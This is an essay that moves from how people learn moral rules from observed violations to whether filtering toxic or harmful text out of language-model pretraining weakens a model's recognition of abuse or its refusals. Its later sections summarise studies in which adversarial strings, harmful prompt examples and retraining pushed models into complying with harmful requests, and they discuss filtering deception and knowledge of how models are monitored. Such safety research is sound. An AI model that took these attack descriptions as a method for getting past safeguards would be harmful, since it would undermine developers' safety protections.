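Experiments on norms usually give participants examples of violations and ask what else the rule forbids. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) examines how people learn that some rules forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it. A rule against stealing, for instance, does not normally require us to stop every theft.

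In experiments described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every sample showed someone whose action caused a certain outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions that caused similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent the outcome. To teach them that the rule covered omissions, the researchers had to include omissions among the samples.

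Suppose a new farmhand sees the farmer reprimand three people who had each opened a gate and left it open. The narrow rule would be "do not leave a gate open after opening it". The wide rule would also forbid walking past a gate that someone else had left open. Assume that violations of the wide rule are split equally between the two kinds. By the size principle, each of these three reprimands then doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. If the farmhand began by thinking the two rules equally likely, the odds are now $2^3$, or 8, to 1 for the narrow rule, a probability of about 89%. A single reprimand for walking past an open gate would reduce that probability to zero.

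But if 90% of the reprimands under the wide rule would also be for opening a gate, three reprimands for opening a gate would favour the narrow rule by only about 1.4 to 1. This is realistic, because an observer can easily fail to notice that somebody did nothing.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, points out that many everyday norms cover omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. The size principle allows a learner to widen a rule, but the learner needs evidence that the rule covers more, or some other reason to expect a wide rule.

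May describes another distinction that learners could draw in the same way, between harm that someone intends and harm that they only foresee. A child who makes a classmate cry to distract a teacher intends the crying, but a child who sets off the fire alarm might only foresee that the noise will make the classmate cry. If adults always object to the first kind of harm and never to the second, a learner has reason to think the rule covers only intended harm.

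### Learning from violations reverses the usual mistake

These learners see violations and infer what is permitted, whereas the clerk in the planning office saw permitted gifts and inferred what was forbidden. The size principle favours a narrow category in both cases, but for the farmhand the category is the set of forbidden acts, so narrowing it leaves more acts permitted.

Seeing only compliance or only violations can lead people to opposite mistakes about the same norm. A farmhand who has only seen colleagues close every gate they pass might conclude that leaving any gate open is forbidden, which could be too strict. Another who has only seen people reprimanded for opening gates might conclude that walking past an open one is fine, which could be too lax. Either farmhand could correct the mistake by seeing the right example of the other kind, and the second could also correct it by seeing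 someone reprimanded for walking past an open gate.

People who learn from violations often assume that everything else is allowed, but potential harm can make them more cautious. *Unspoken Rules* reports that participants in the experiments on closure rules who had learned prohibitions were less inclined to infer that an unmentioned action was permitted if it could be harmful. Participants who had learned both a permission and a prohibition still tended to assume that unmentioned actions were permitted.

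### Expectations about new rules

The size principle alone does not explain how quickly people settle on narrow rules. With the farmhand's numbers, one violation favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. But Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred from a single violation that the rule covered only intentionally causing the outcome. The participants seem to have expected such a rule before they saw the example.

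Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire this expectation from the other rules they have learned, though they might instead be born with it. Most of those rules forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a belief of this kind an overhypothesis. If every bag of marbles we have opened held only one colour, one marble from a new bag is enough to guess the colour of the rest. Similarly, a farmhand who believes that nine rules in ten forbid only causing an outcome starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule, and one reprimand for opening a gate raises them to 18 to 1.

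Ayars and Nichols tested whether experience with other rules could change the expectation. In one study, some participants learned three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome, while others learned three that prohibited only producing it. When everyone then learned a new rule, the first group was more likely to think that it also prohibited allowing the outcome. In another study, three rules against allowing an outcome had a stronger effect than one. In a third, participants saw examples of laws that either did or did not punish people for accidents. Those who had seen accidents punished were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

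What people learn from one violation of a rule depends on which violations of other rules they have seen. A person who knows many rules may need very few examples to learn a new one, but may make mistakes if the new rule is unusual.

The results count against an innate bias so rigid that evidence about other rules has no effect on it. They don't show that the original expectation was learned, because people could be born with an expectation that experience can change. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, allows that some early social abilities are probably innate but doubts that children also need an innate faculty specifically for morality.

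Lopez starts from word learning. When three- and four-year-olds heard a new word used for one Dalmatian, they applied it to dogs in general, but when they heard it used for three Dalmatians, they applied it only to Dalmatians. Lopez suggests that children might learn the difference between acts and omissions in a similar way. Adults may scold a child more for taking another child's biscuit than for refusing to share one, and the child could form a general rule from a few scenes of different kinds. The dog experiment did not test whether children learn moral rules this way.

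### Learning whom a norm covers

A rule also has limits on whom it applies to. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti people of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but acceptable to steal from villagers. More ordinary rules have similar limits. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people infer these limits from violations. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each labelled "This is against the rule." They judged whether the rule applied to other islanders and to a visitor from a third group, then repeated the task with hats.

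The researchers varied how much of the population belonged to the group that broke the rule. If the rule covered everyone, four violations from a small minority would be a strange coincidence, so they are strong evidence of a narrow rule, much stronger than four from a large majority. If people assumed that every group has its own rules, the group's size should have made no difference.

Participants applied the rule to the other group more often when the violations came from a larger group. They did so 28% of the time when the violations came from a group making up 20% of the population, 39% when that group made up half, and 48% when it made up 80%. In a further condition with only one group on the island, participants extended the rule to the visitor 72% of the time, compared with 42% when the violations came from the 20% minority.

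Participants nonetheless favoured wide rules much more than the size principle predicts for someone who initially considers narrow and wide rules equally likely. Partington and colleagues think people may expect norms to apply broadly unless they learn otherwise. We can calculate how strong that expectation would have to be by treating the share of participants' judgments as a probability.

| Share of islanders in the group breaking the rule | Predicted probability of a wide rule | Judgments that the rule covers the other group | Starting odds needed to explain the judgments |
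|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |

No single starting expectation fits all three conditions. People may differ in how strongly they expect wide rules, but they may also learn less from each violation than the formula assumes. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) explain in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, that the formula treats the violations as random draws from all those the rule covers. Participants saw four islanders picked out in a video and had no particular reason to think the choice was random.

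The researchers repeated the two most informative conditions with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds responded to group size much as adults did. They applied the rule to everyone in 24% of interpretable trials when the violations came from the small minority, compared with 55% when they came from the large majority. Five- and six-year-olds applied it to everyone about 60% of the time in both conditions. But when the children had to state the rule in their own words, even the younger ones who gave a clear answer were somewhat sensitive to group size.

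Partington and colleagues say their participants learned without explicit negative evidence, although all the examples were violations. By negative evidence they mean being told whom the rule does not cover. Learning a rule from violations alone is like learning a language from correct sentences alone in that the learner sees only one side of the boundary. The experiment shows how much people can infer about the other side. It does not show that they needed the violations, because no group had to learn the rule from permitted behaviour instead.

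### Children's own transgressions

Young children break rules often, so they rarely have to learn from good conduct alone. In *Infants' Unprovoked Acts of Force Toward Others* (2016), Dahl studied hitting, biting and kicking in children under two. Many of these acts were unprovoked, and the infants often showed no sign of anger. An infant may hit someone out of curiosity or in play, then see that person cry or hear a parent object.

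In *Mothers' Tone of Voice Depends on the Nature of Infants' Transgressions*, Dahl, Sherlock and colleagues (2014) found that mothers tended to sound angrier when an infant hurt someone and more fearful when the infant did something dangerous. The tone might therefore help a child distinguish a norm against harming others from a warning about a hot stove.

Other children also provide evidence. Smetana (1984), in *Toddlers' Social Interactions Regarding Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, observed toddlers in day care. Both adults and other children responded when one child hurt another or took a toy, but usually only adults responded when a child broke a convention, such as a rule about where to sit. A victim's tears show the child both that the act is wrong and why, while a bare "no" doesn't explain why.

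Children learn early to treat moral rules differently from social conventions. In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981), Smetana asked children about transgressions such as hitting and failing to say grace before a snack. Even children of about three tended to judge that hitting would be wrong without a rule against it, but they were more willing to accept skipping grace if no rule required it.

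Adults seldom explain a rule's limits in general terms. An analysis of parent-child conversations, which Partington and colleagues cite, suggests that young children rarely hear explicit moral instruction, and that most of what they do hear is injunctions such as "no!" and "don't!". These are reactions to particular acts, which may be among the most common violations that a child sees marked as wrong.

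But the observations don't show that children need to hurt someone, or see someone get hurt, to learn not to hurt others. Researchers can't raise a comparison group of children who never encounter a transgression. Children who have felt pain might also infer that others dislike it, and children can infer some norms from a single permitted act.

### Learning from worked errors

Education researchers can give one group of students examples of mistakes and another group only correct solutions, a comparison that is impossible with moral development. In *The Effectiveness of Using Incorrect Examples to Support Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), Durkin and Rittle-Johnson had schoolchildren compare ways of placing decimals on a number line. Children often think 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. The students who compared incorrect examples with correct ones learned more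 than those who compared only correct ones.

Such errors can be less useful to beginners. In *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples*, Große and Renkl (2007) taught university students probability with either correct solutions alone or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. The mixture helped students who already knew more about the subject to solve unfamiliar problems, but students who knew less did better with only correct solutions. Pointing out where the errors were helped these students. Someone who does not yet understand a method may be unable to tell which step is the mistake, even when told the solution is wrong.

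These studies support the claim that marked errors help people learn better. They don't show that errors are necessary, because students who saw only correct solutions learned too. Arithmetic also differs from morality because a student can often check an answer by calculation, while someone who misleads a customer may never find out that the customer feels cheated.

People can also learn from having their own choices corrected. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly' (2025)* describes an experiment in which 130 adults repeatedly chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group was shown as a die with silhouettes of people inside its dots, and the two groups were always the same size. The correct choice was the die with more dots under one hidden rule and the die with fewer under another. Participants who heard "correct" or "incorrect" after each of 30 choices learned their rule and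 kept following it for 20 more choices without feedback. Because the feedback covered both right and wrong choices, the experiment does not show what participants learned from each.

### From invented rules to moral ones

Rules about ribbons and dice are far simpler than a norm against deception. Participants have no earlier knowledge of these rules, so researchers can control what evidence they receive, but participants may also have no reason to care about them. In a second hostage experiment, one group sometimes had more people than the other. When the learned rule favoured the smaller group, participants preferred to save the larger one, because their existing concern for saving lives mattered more to them than the rule.

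That concern also limits what we can conclude from the experiments about how people first learn morality. Participants already knew what it means to cause an outcome, intend it or break a rule, and even the five-year-olds understood "against the rule". The experiments show how people choose between rules they can already imagine, but not how they acquired these ideas. General learning abilities may be enough, as Lopez suggests, but these experiments did not test that.

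Most moral rules also have a purpose, and a learner can use it to work out a rule's limits. *Learning social rules* objects that generalising cautiously from examples makes sense when a rule is arbitrary, but that people can ask what a moral rule is for and extend or correct it accordingly. A farmhand who knows that the gates keep cattle off the road does not need to see anyone reprimanded for walking past an open one, because the cattle will get out whoever opened it. Similarly, a person who understands that the norm against deception protects people from being misled can see what is wrong with an advertisement that misleads with a true sentence.

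A norm's purpose does not settle every case, because norms have exceptions that learners may have to discover through experience. May gives the example of white lies. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely specify the exceptions, and children gradually learn that people don't get punished for white lies and that some cause little hurt. They learn from these permitted cases that the prohibition is narrower than they had thought.

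Adults can make the same kind of correction without anyone teaching them a new rule. May argues that many Americans became more accepting of gay people after someone they already loved and respected came out. They could not consistently accept a daughter's same-sex relationship while condemning other people's. In May's account, they resolved this inconsistency by thinking through a case they knew well, not by counting examples of what others approved or condemned.

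## Whether filtering weakens a model's recognition of toxicity

Researchers can train a language model on text from which they have removed most transgressions of one kind, an experiment they could not run with children. They have done this most often with toxic language, such as abuse and hate speech, because classifiers can score millions of documents for toxicity. This makes it easy to filter out of the training text and to measure in what a model writes. A model that has read less abuse will probably write less of it, but it is harder to predict whether it will also be worse at telling abuse from harmless speech.

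### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the pretraining data. They filtered for toxicity with Perspective, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be toxic. They removed documents that scored above a threshold, trying several from 0.95 down to 0.3. For one model, they instead removed the documents with the lowest scores.

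To measure propensity, the researchers prompted the models and checked how often the continuations were toxic. To measure recognition, they trained each model further on examples of text labelled offensive or harmless, then tested it on new examples. The table compares each model with one trained on all of C4, a large collection of web pages.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in recognition | Change in toxic output |
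|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Lowest scores (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Every filter that removed toxic text also weakened the model's recognition of toxicity, but the first few steps of filtering weakened it only slightly. With a threshold of 0.5, a developer could cut toxic output by about a third while reducing recognition by less than 2%.

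The strictest filter weakened recognition much more on some tests than on others. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the last round of DynaHate, whose examples people wrote to fool a hate-speech classifier, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Subtlety alone doesn't explain the difference, because much of the toxicity in ToxiGen is also implicit.

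These results are relevant to the idea that a developer could filter violations out of pretraining and show the model labelled violations later. Every model had trained on labelled examples before the test. This later training almost made up for the filtering on ToxiGen, but not on DynaHate.

The strictest filter also removed 39% of the data, so the loss might have come from having less text of any kind. Results from other models in the study are evidence against this. A quality filter that removed more than half of C4 improved recognition by 1.8%. In a second collection, the Pile, removing code and mathematics cut the data by 19% and left recognition almost unchanged. Removing books, which were among the sources with the most toxic text, cut the data by 7% and lowered recognition by 1.3%.

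The smaller changes are less reliable, because the researchers trained most of these models only once. Their two sets of scores for training on all of C4 differ by 1.9 points on one test. The gain from removing the least toxic text could therefore be noise, but the fall of 8.6 points on DynaHate probably isn't.

Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers give priority to recognition during pretraining and reduce toxic output afterwards.

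### Why Meta kept toxic text in Llama 2

Meta took much the same approach with its 2023 open-weight models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company left out some websites with a lot of personal information but did not filter for toxicity. Meta reasoned that this would make the models more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, reduce the risk of accidentally removing text about some demographic groups, and allow the chat models to be trained for safety with fewer examples.

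Longpre and colleagues' results support the first reason, and later audits support the second. In one of these audits, Stranisci and colleagues found that a common word list flagged mentions of transgender people especially often.

The evidence for the third reason is weaker. Meta reports that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer safety examples, but gives no figures. It also cites Korbak and colleagues, but they tagged the toxic sentences in their training data, while those in Llama 2's data were untagged. The claim also may not hold for every subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that models trained on filtered data could still learn to refuse medical questions.

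Keeping the toxic text may have made Llama 2 more likely to produce it. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote toxic text in 21% of cases on a test based on ToxiGen, compared with 15% for Falcon, a model of the same size. Meta suggested that its light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did no better than other models, and warned against deploying it without safety training. But these models differed in many other ways. To isolate the effect of toxic text, researchers have to vary its amount and keep the rest of the training the same.

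### Why exposure might make toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They suspected that a model trained on more toxic text would represent toxicity more distinctly, which would make toxicity easier to suppress in post-training.

The argument starts from how neural networks store concepts. A network's activations form a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. A network usually has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap.

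Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for informal speech. If a developer pushes the activations away from toxicity, the model will also write more formally. This side effect would be smaller if the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature's direction:

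$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|.$$

It is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it points the same way as another or exactly the opposite way.

They first tested the idea on tiny networks with only four dimensions. The training data came from three artificial sources, each of which generated sequences from the same four symbols in its own way. This gave the networks $3 \times 4 = 12$ features to represent. When $N$ directions share $M$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

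$$\sqrt{\frac{N - M}{(N-1)M}},$$

which is about 0.43 for 12 directions in four dimensions.

The researchers then varied the share of data from one source, training ten networks on each mixture. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8. This suggests that a network keeps common features more separate than rare ones, but these networks were trained on strings of four symbols, which are very different from abusive language.

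### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They trained every version on the same text from C4, which they treated as almost free of toxicity. To this they added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abuse, so that its share of the data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. The total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the 4chan posts did not replace any clean text, a loss of clean text cannot explain the results. The posts had no added labels or warnings, so the abuse was mostly bare violations.

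Training on a larger share of 4chan posts made the base models more accurate when asked whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic.

The researchers trained a separate probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, which help it combine information from different parts of a text. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the clean one (95% confidence interval: 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but the exposed model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate. These heads matter most for steering, a method that shifts the activations of selected heads away from toxicity while the model writes.

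Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful language and two kinds of post-training: fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table shows how toxic the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts were, from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly they predict it.

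| Treatment | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

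Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering applied to both, it was less than half as toxic as the clean model, and its loss was only slightly higher.

### How strong the evidence is

The benefit of exposing a model to toxic data depends heavily on what happens after pretraining. The results of Li and colleagues therefore support a narrower conclusion than the "definitive answer" they say they have given on whether developers should filter such data. After fine-tuning, the exposed model was only 1.7 points less toxic than the clean one, and a gap this small could be chance because the researchers trained each version only twice. After preference training, the gap was 11.4 points. Neither method used data specifically about abuse, and safety training might have produced different results. The steering also has to stay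 on, and a developer cannot ensure that once a model's weights are public.

Strong steering raised the exposed model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability it assigned to the correct next token fell to about 54% of its former value on average (geometric mean, $e^{-0.61} \approx 0.54$). The clean model's loss rose less at the same steering strength, so comparing the two models at a similar loss is fairer than comparing them at the same strength.

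On ToxiGen, the exposed model still does better in this comparison. With weak steering, it scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model with medium steering scored 28.3 at a loss of 2.72. But the advantage nearly disappears on the second test, RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished passages that models tend to continue with toxic text. There, the exposed model with medium steering scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88. The probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, which may be why steering helped the exposed model more on ToxiGen.

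Li and colleagues also tried to make the models comply with harmful requests by adding strings of text optimised by a search program. Under strong steering, these attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the exposed one. With only 200 prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The amount of toxic text matters too. With steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan posts was the least toxic. The benefit shrank at higher percentages, although the steered models remained less toxic than the clean one. After preference training, toxicity was lowest at 15% 4chan posts, with a score of 26.9, and rose to 29.3 at 20%. These percentages are large compared with Llama 2's English pretraining data, in which a classifier rated only about 0.2% of documents as more likely toxic than not. The comparison is rough because documents and tokens are different units,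 but the results are still weak evidence about whether removing the small amount of toxic text in an ordinary collection would do any harm.

It is also unclear whether the toxicity of the 4chan posts caused the improvement. The posts also contain slang, jokes and arguments that are rare in C4, and adding them meant training on more text. Li and colleagues tested general knowledge in models trained on equal amounts of text and found little change. To isolate the effect of toxicity, they would also have needed a model trained on the same number of harmless forum posts.

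The main comparison was with clean text, so it does not show whether unmarked violations work better than marked ones. Li and colleagues also tested two models trained with tagging methods developed at Nvidia. These scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, compared with 16.3 for the exposed model with weak steering. But the paper does not specify whether the tagged data included the 4chan posts. If it did not, the tagged models had much less toxic text to learn from. A fairer test would train two models on the same posts, marked for one and unmarked for the other.

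The clean model had probably seen some abuse too. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, a classifier found toxicity or harmful portrayals of social groups in 2,948 sentences that had passed all four pretraining filters. Some of these classifications may be wrong, but filtering rarely removes all toxic text. The experiments therefore compare models that saw less abuse with models that saw more, and cannot show what a model would recognise if it had never seen any.

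### Later experiments on toxicity and harm

Some later work favours making models learn less from toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which parts of the training data contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. This made models up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training did, and up to three times less toxic than methods such as preference training. The result shows that a developer can greatly reduce toxicity without adding toxic text, though a model trained this way might be worse at recognising abuse. It does not directly contradict Li and colleagues, who added far more toxic text than models normally read.

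*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes the kind of control that the 4chan experiment lacked. In a small training collection, 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the models' social biases and slightly lowered their general performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic sentences themselves had contributed to the bias. The experiment measured bias rather than recognition, so its result is compatible with the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found.

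In the closest later test of recognition, Sam and colleagues found that probes worked better on models whose pretraining introduced marked violations earlier. The difference was substantial when the data included tags but only slight when it did not. This fits the small average gain in the 4chan experiment and suggests that marking violations may improve recognition more than exposure alone does. The study doesn't settle this, because none of its models were trained on harmful text that was neither tagged nor rewritten.

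*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites the finding that toxic data can be beneficial and suggests that something similar explains its own results with text about AI systems. However, the helpful examples it describes show AI systems reasoning through high-stakes decisions and choosing well, so they do not support the claim that models need to see violations.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale, training models of up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers switched off learning on documents that a classifier rated as harmful (5.5% of the tokens). Others learned from all the documents, with short comments added to many of them in which an AI assistant judged the content by a written set of values. The models trained with comments resisted attempts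 to get around their refusals better than either the ordinary or the filtered model.

One of the study's smaller experiments comes close to testing whether a model can learn from the comments alone, though the study did not test recognition of toxicity. The researchers had a model learn from the comments but not from the harmful documents around them, which it could still read as context. They then gave it multiple-choice questions in which only one of the four answers complied with the written values. It did about as well as a model that had never seen the comments, while a model that learned from both the documents and the comments did better.

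## Why harm and deception may differ from factual knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering kept models largely ignorant of dangerous biology with little loss of other abilities. Filtering out toxic or harmful text has worked less well. It weakened models' ability to recognize toxicity and, in *Safety Pretraining*, made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Researchers have proposed two explanations, both based on what the filter is meant to remove.

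### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a language model needs specific training documents to learn scientific knowledge, but not to acquire a propensity such as a readiness to insult people or to go along with harmful requests. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns any particular piece of it from a small share of the training documents. If a filter removes those documents, the model can't easily get the knowledge anywhere else. Propensities don't require precise knowledge. For example, a model can build an insult out of ordinary words and sentence patterns, so a readiness to insult people can reappear after a filter has removed the insults.

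On this view, the claim that models must understand bad behaviour to resist it may be true of propensities but not of knowledge.

To test the idea, O'Brien and colleagues took two models with 1.7 billion parameters from *Safety Pretraining*. One had trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxicity and harm, and both had learned to follow instructions. The researchers attacked them in several ways. In one attack, they put examples of harmful requests and compliant answers in the prompt, followed by a new request. In another, they retrained the models on 3,900 such examples for about 1,200 steps. They also tested versions of both models with additional safeguards.

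Filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to retraining but substantially more vulnerable to the examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which had complemented filtering in the biology experiments, was effective here too.

This is the pattern that O'Brien and colleagues expected, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. The models were much smaller than those in the biology experiments, with different training data and a different filter, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold for large models. The scoring also mixed knowledge with willingness to comply, which they wanted to separate. The grader considered how correct and specific an answer was as well as whether the model had tried to comply, so a willing model would have scored lower if it lacked the knowledge to answer well.

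Filtering does reduce some propensities, since models trained on less toxic text also wrote less of it. But the reduction may not last when someone retrains the model or gives it a prompt that elicits the behavior.

### Models that know no medicine

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* offers a second explanation and evidence about the first. Rathi and Radford tried to keep models from learning medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with three kinds of filter. Document filtering removed whole pages that a classifier rated as medical. Token removal replaced each medical token with a placeholder and kept the rest of the page. With masking, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them.

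About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, and in 37% of documents, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Yet the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, one model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

A filter can therefore remove knowledge that isn't rare. It may matter more whether a classifier can find the knowledge, and medicine is relatively easy to find because it has so many words of its own. Removing individual tokens also worked much better than removing whole documents. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering.

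Rathi and Radford then trained probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens, to test whether models with so little medical knowledge could still recognise medical text. The probes were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as model size increased.

They also trained the largest models to refuse, using health questions from the public paired with one-sentence refusals and general questions paired with ordinary answers. On new questions, the models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general questions. The models trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. Those trained with document filtering did badly, refusing general questions almost as often as health questions.

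This last problem may have come more from the form of the refusal than from what the model knew. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the model trained with document filtering refused few general questions, though token removal still gave the best results.

These findings weaken the argument that a model needs knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. A model with almost no medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than one with a good deal of it.

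### Unfamiliar words and familiar ones

Rathi and Radford think the models succeeded because token removal made the task easy. The models had never trained on medical words, so they could refuse a medical question just by detecting that its words were unfamiliar.

The differences between the filters fit this explanation fairly well. Token removal, which hid medical words from the model, produced the most refusals of health questions. Masking, which let the model read the words as context and so would have left them less strange, brought no improvement. Document filtering removed only about 18% of the pages and left many medical words in the rest, so it may have removed much of the knowledge without making the words unfamiliar.

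Another test supports the explanation more directly. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A model that has learned only that both are unfamiliar should struggle to separate them, and the models trained with token removal or masking did much worse than the unfiltered model. But the researchers ran this test only on models with 61 million parameters. Small filtered models had also been worse at telling medical text from other text, and larger ones had caught up, so larger models might catch up on this test too.

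The refusal experiment did not include near misses, which are acceptable questions that resemble ones the model should refuse. Rathi and Radford had removed medical questions from the general set and wanted the models to refuse every health question, even "Can lung cancer be cured?". A model could therefore do well by refusing anything with unfamiliar vocabulary. A developer who wanted a model to explain how a vaccine works but not how to make a virus more infectious would need it to distinguish between questions that share a vocabulary.

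Unfamiliar words can help a model recognize medical text, but toxic language often uses ordinary words. "Go back where you came from" can be abuse, yet a model will have read each of those words thousands of times in directions, travel writing and family letters. The words remain familiar even after a filter removes their toxic uses. This could explain why filtering weakened recognition of toxicity but hardly affected recognition of medicine.

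Similarly, a fraudulent letter offering investors 3% a month uses the same vocabulary as an honest letter about a pension fund. Some words, such as "Ponzi" and "phishing", are specific to fraud, but a swindler writing to investors doesn't call the investment a Ponzi scheme; journalists, prosecutors and regulators do. A token filter that removed these words would therefore mostly damage marked violations and leave the fraudulent letters intact.

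Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering out text that might make an AI system misbehave, though they have not tested this. This is more plausible for facts, such as details of how developers test and monitor their models, which a filter might withhold as it withholds medical knowledge. It is less plausible for a general inclination to mislead people, because a model can mislead people using only familiar words.

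### Four versions of one sentence

To see what a filter for deception would have to detect, suppose the owner of a house says, "The roof doesn't leak."

In the first case, the roof is sound, the owner believes it is, and the listener is a buyer who takes the sentence as a sincere claim. Each of the other three cases changes one thing from the case before it.

| Case | The roof | The owner believes | The listener takes it as | What the owner has done |
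|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is sound | It is sound | A sincere claim | Told the truth |
| 2 | Leaks | It is sound | A sincere claim | Made a mistake |
| 3 | Leaks | It leaks | A sincere claim | Lied |
| 4 | Leaks | It leaks | A line in a play they are rehearsing | Acted |

The sentence is the same in all four cases, and each neighbouring pair is a near miss. The truth and the mistake differ only in the state of the roof, the mistake and the lie only in what the owner believes, and the lie and the acting only in an understanding between two people.

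The verdict also depends on the norm. The second owner has not lied, but an advertiser who made the same mistake could still breach the FTC's rule against deception, because that rule depends on what consumers are likely to believe. Another owner might wrongly believe that a sound roof leaks and tell the buyer that it doesn't. This is a lie on the traditional definition, although the buyer ends up with a true belief.

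Classifying medical text also requires context. A "virus" may infect a person or a computer, so Rathi and Radford's classifier considers the words on both sides of each token, which usually show which meaning is intended. But whether a property advertisement is deceptive about a roof depends on the roof's condition and what the owner knows about it, and the advertisement may reveal neither.

### What a filter for deception could remove

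Suppose all three owners who are selling put the sentence in their advertisements. A filter that reads only the advertisements has to keep them all or remove them all. It could identify the lie only in a document that also reveals what the owner knew, such as a court judgment against the owner, a novel in which the owner mops the attic before the buyer arrives, a history of a housing scandal, or an advice column telling a cheated buyer how to get the money back.

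A strict filter would therefore remove many accounts of exposed lies while leaving in the lies that nobody exposed. A developer would want nearly the opposite, since exposed lies usually come with an explanation and the others are violations with no explanation.

Some deceptive text is easier to recognise, such as an email that imitates a bank and asks for a password, or a manual that teaches sellers to hide damp. A developer could remove many such documents while keeping most fiction, history and law. This would keep the model from learning some ready-made scripts and techniques, which are a kind of knowledge, but the third owner needed none of them.

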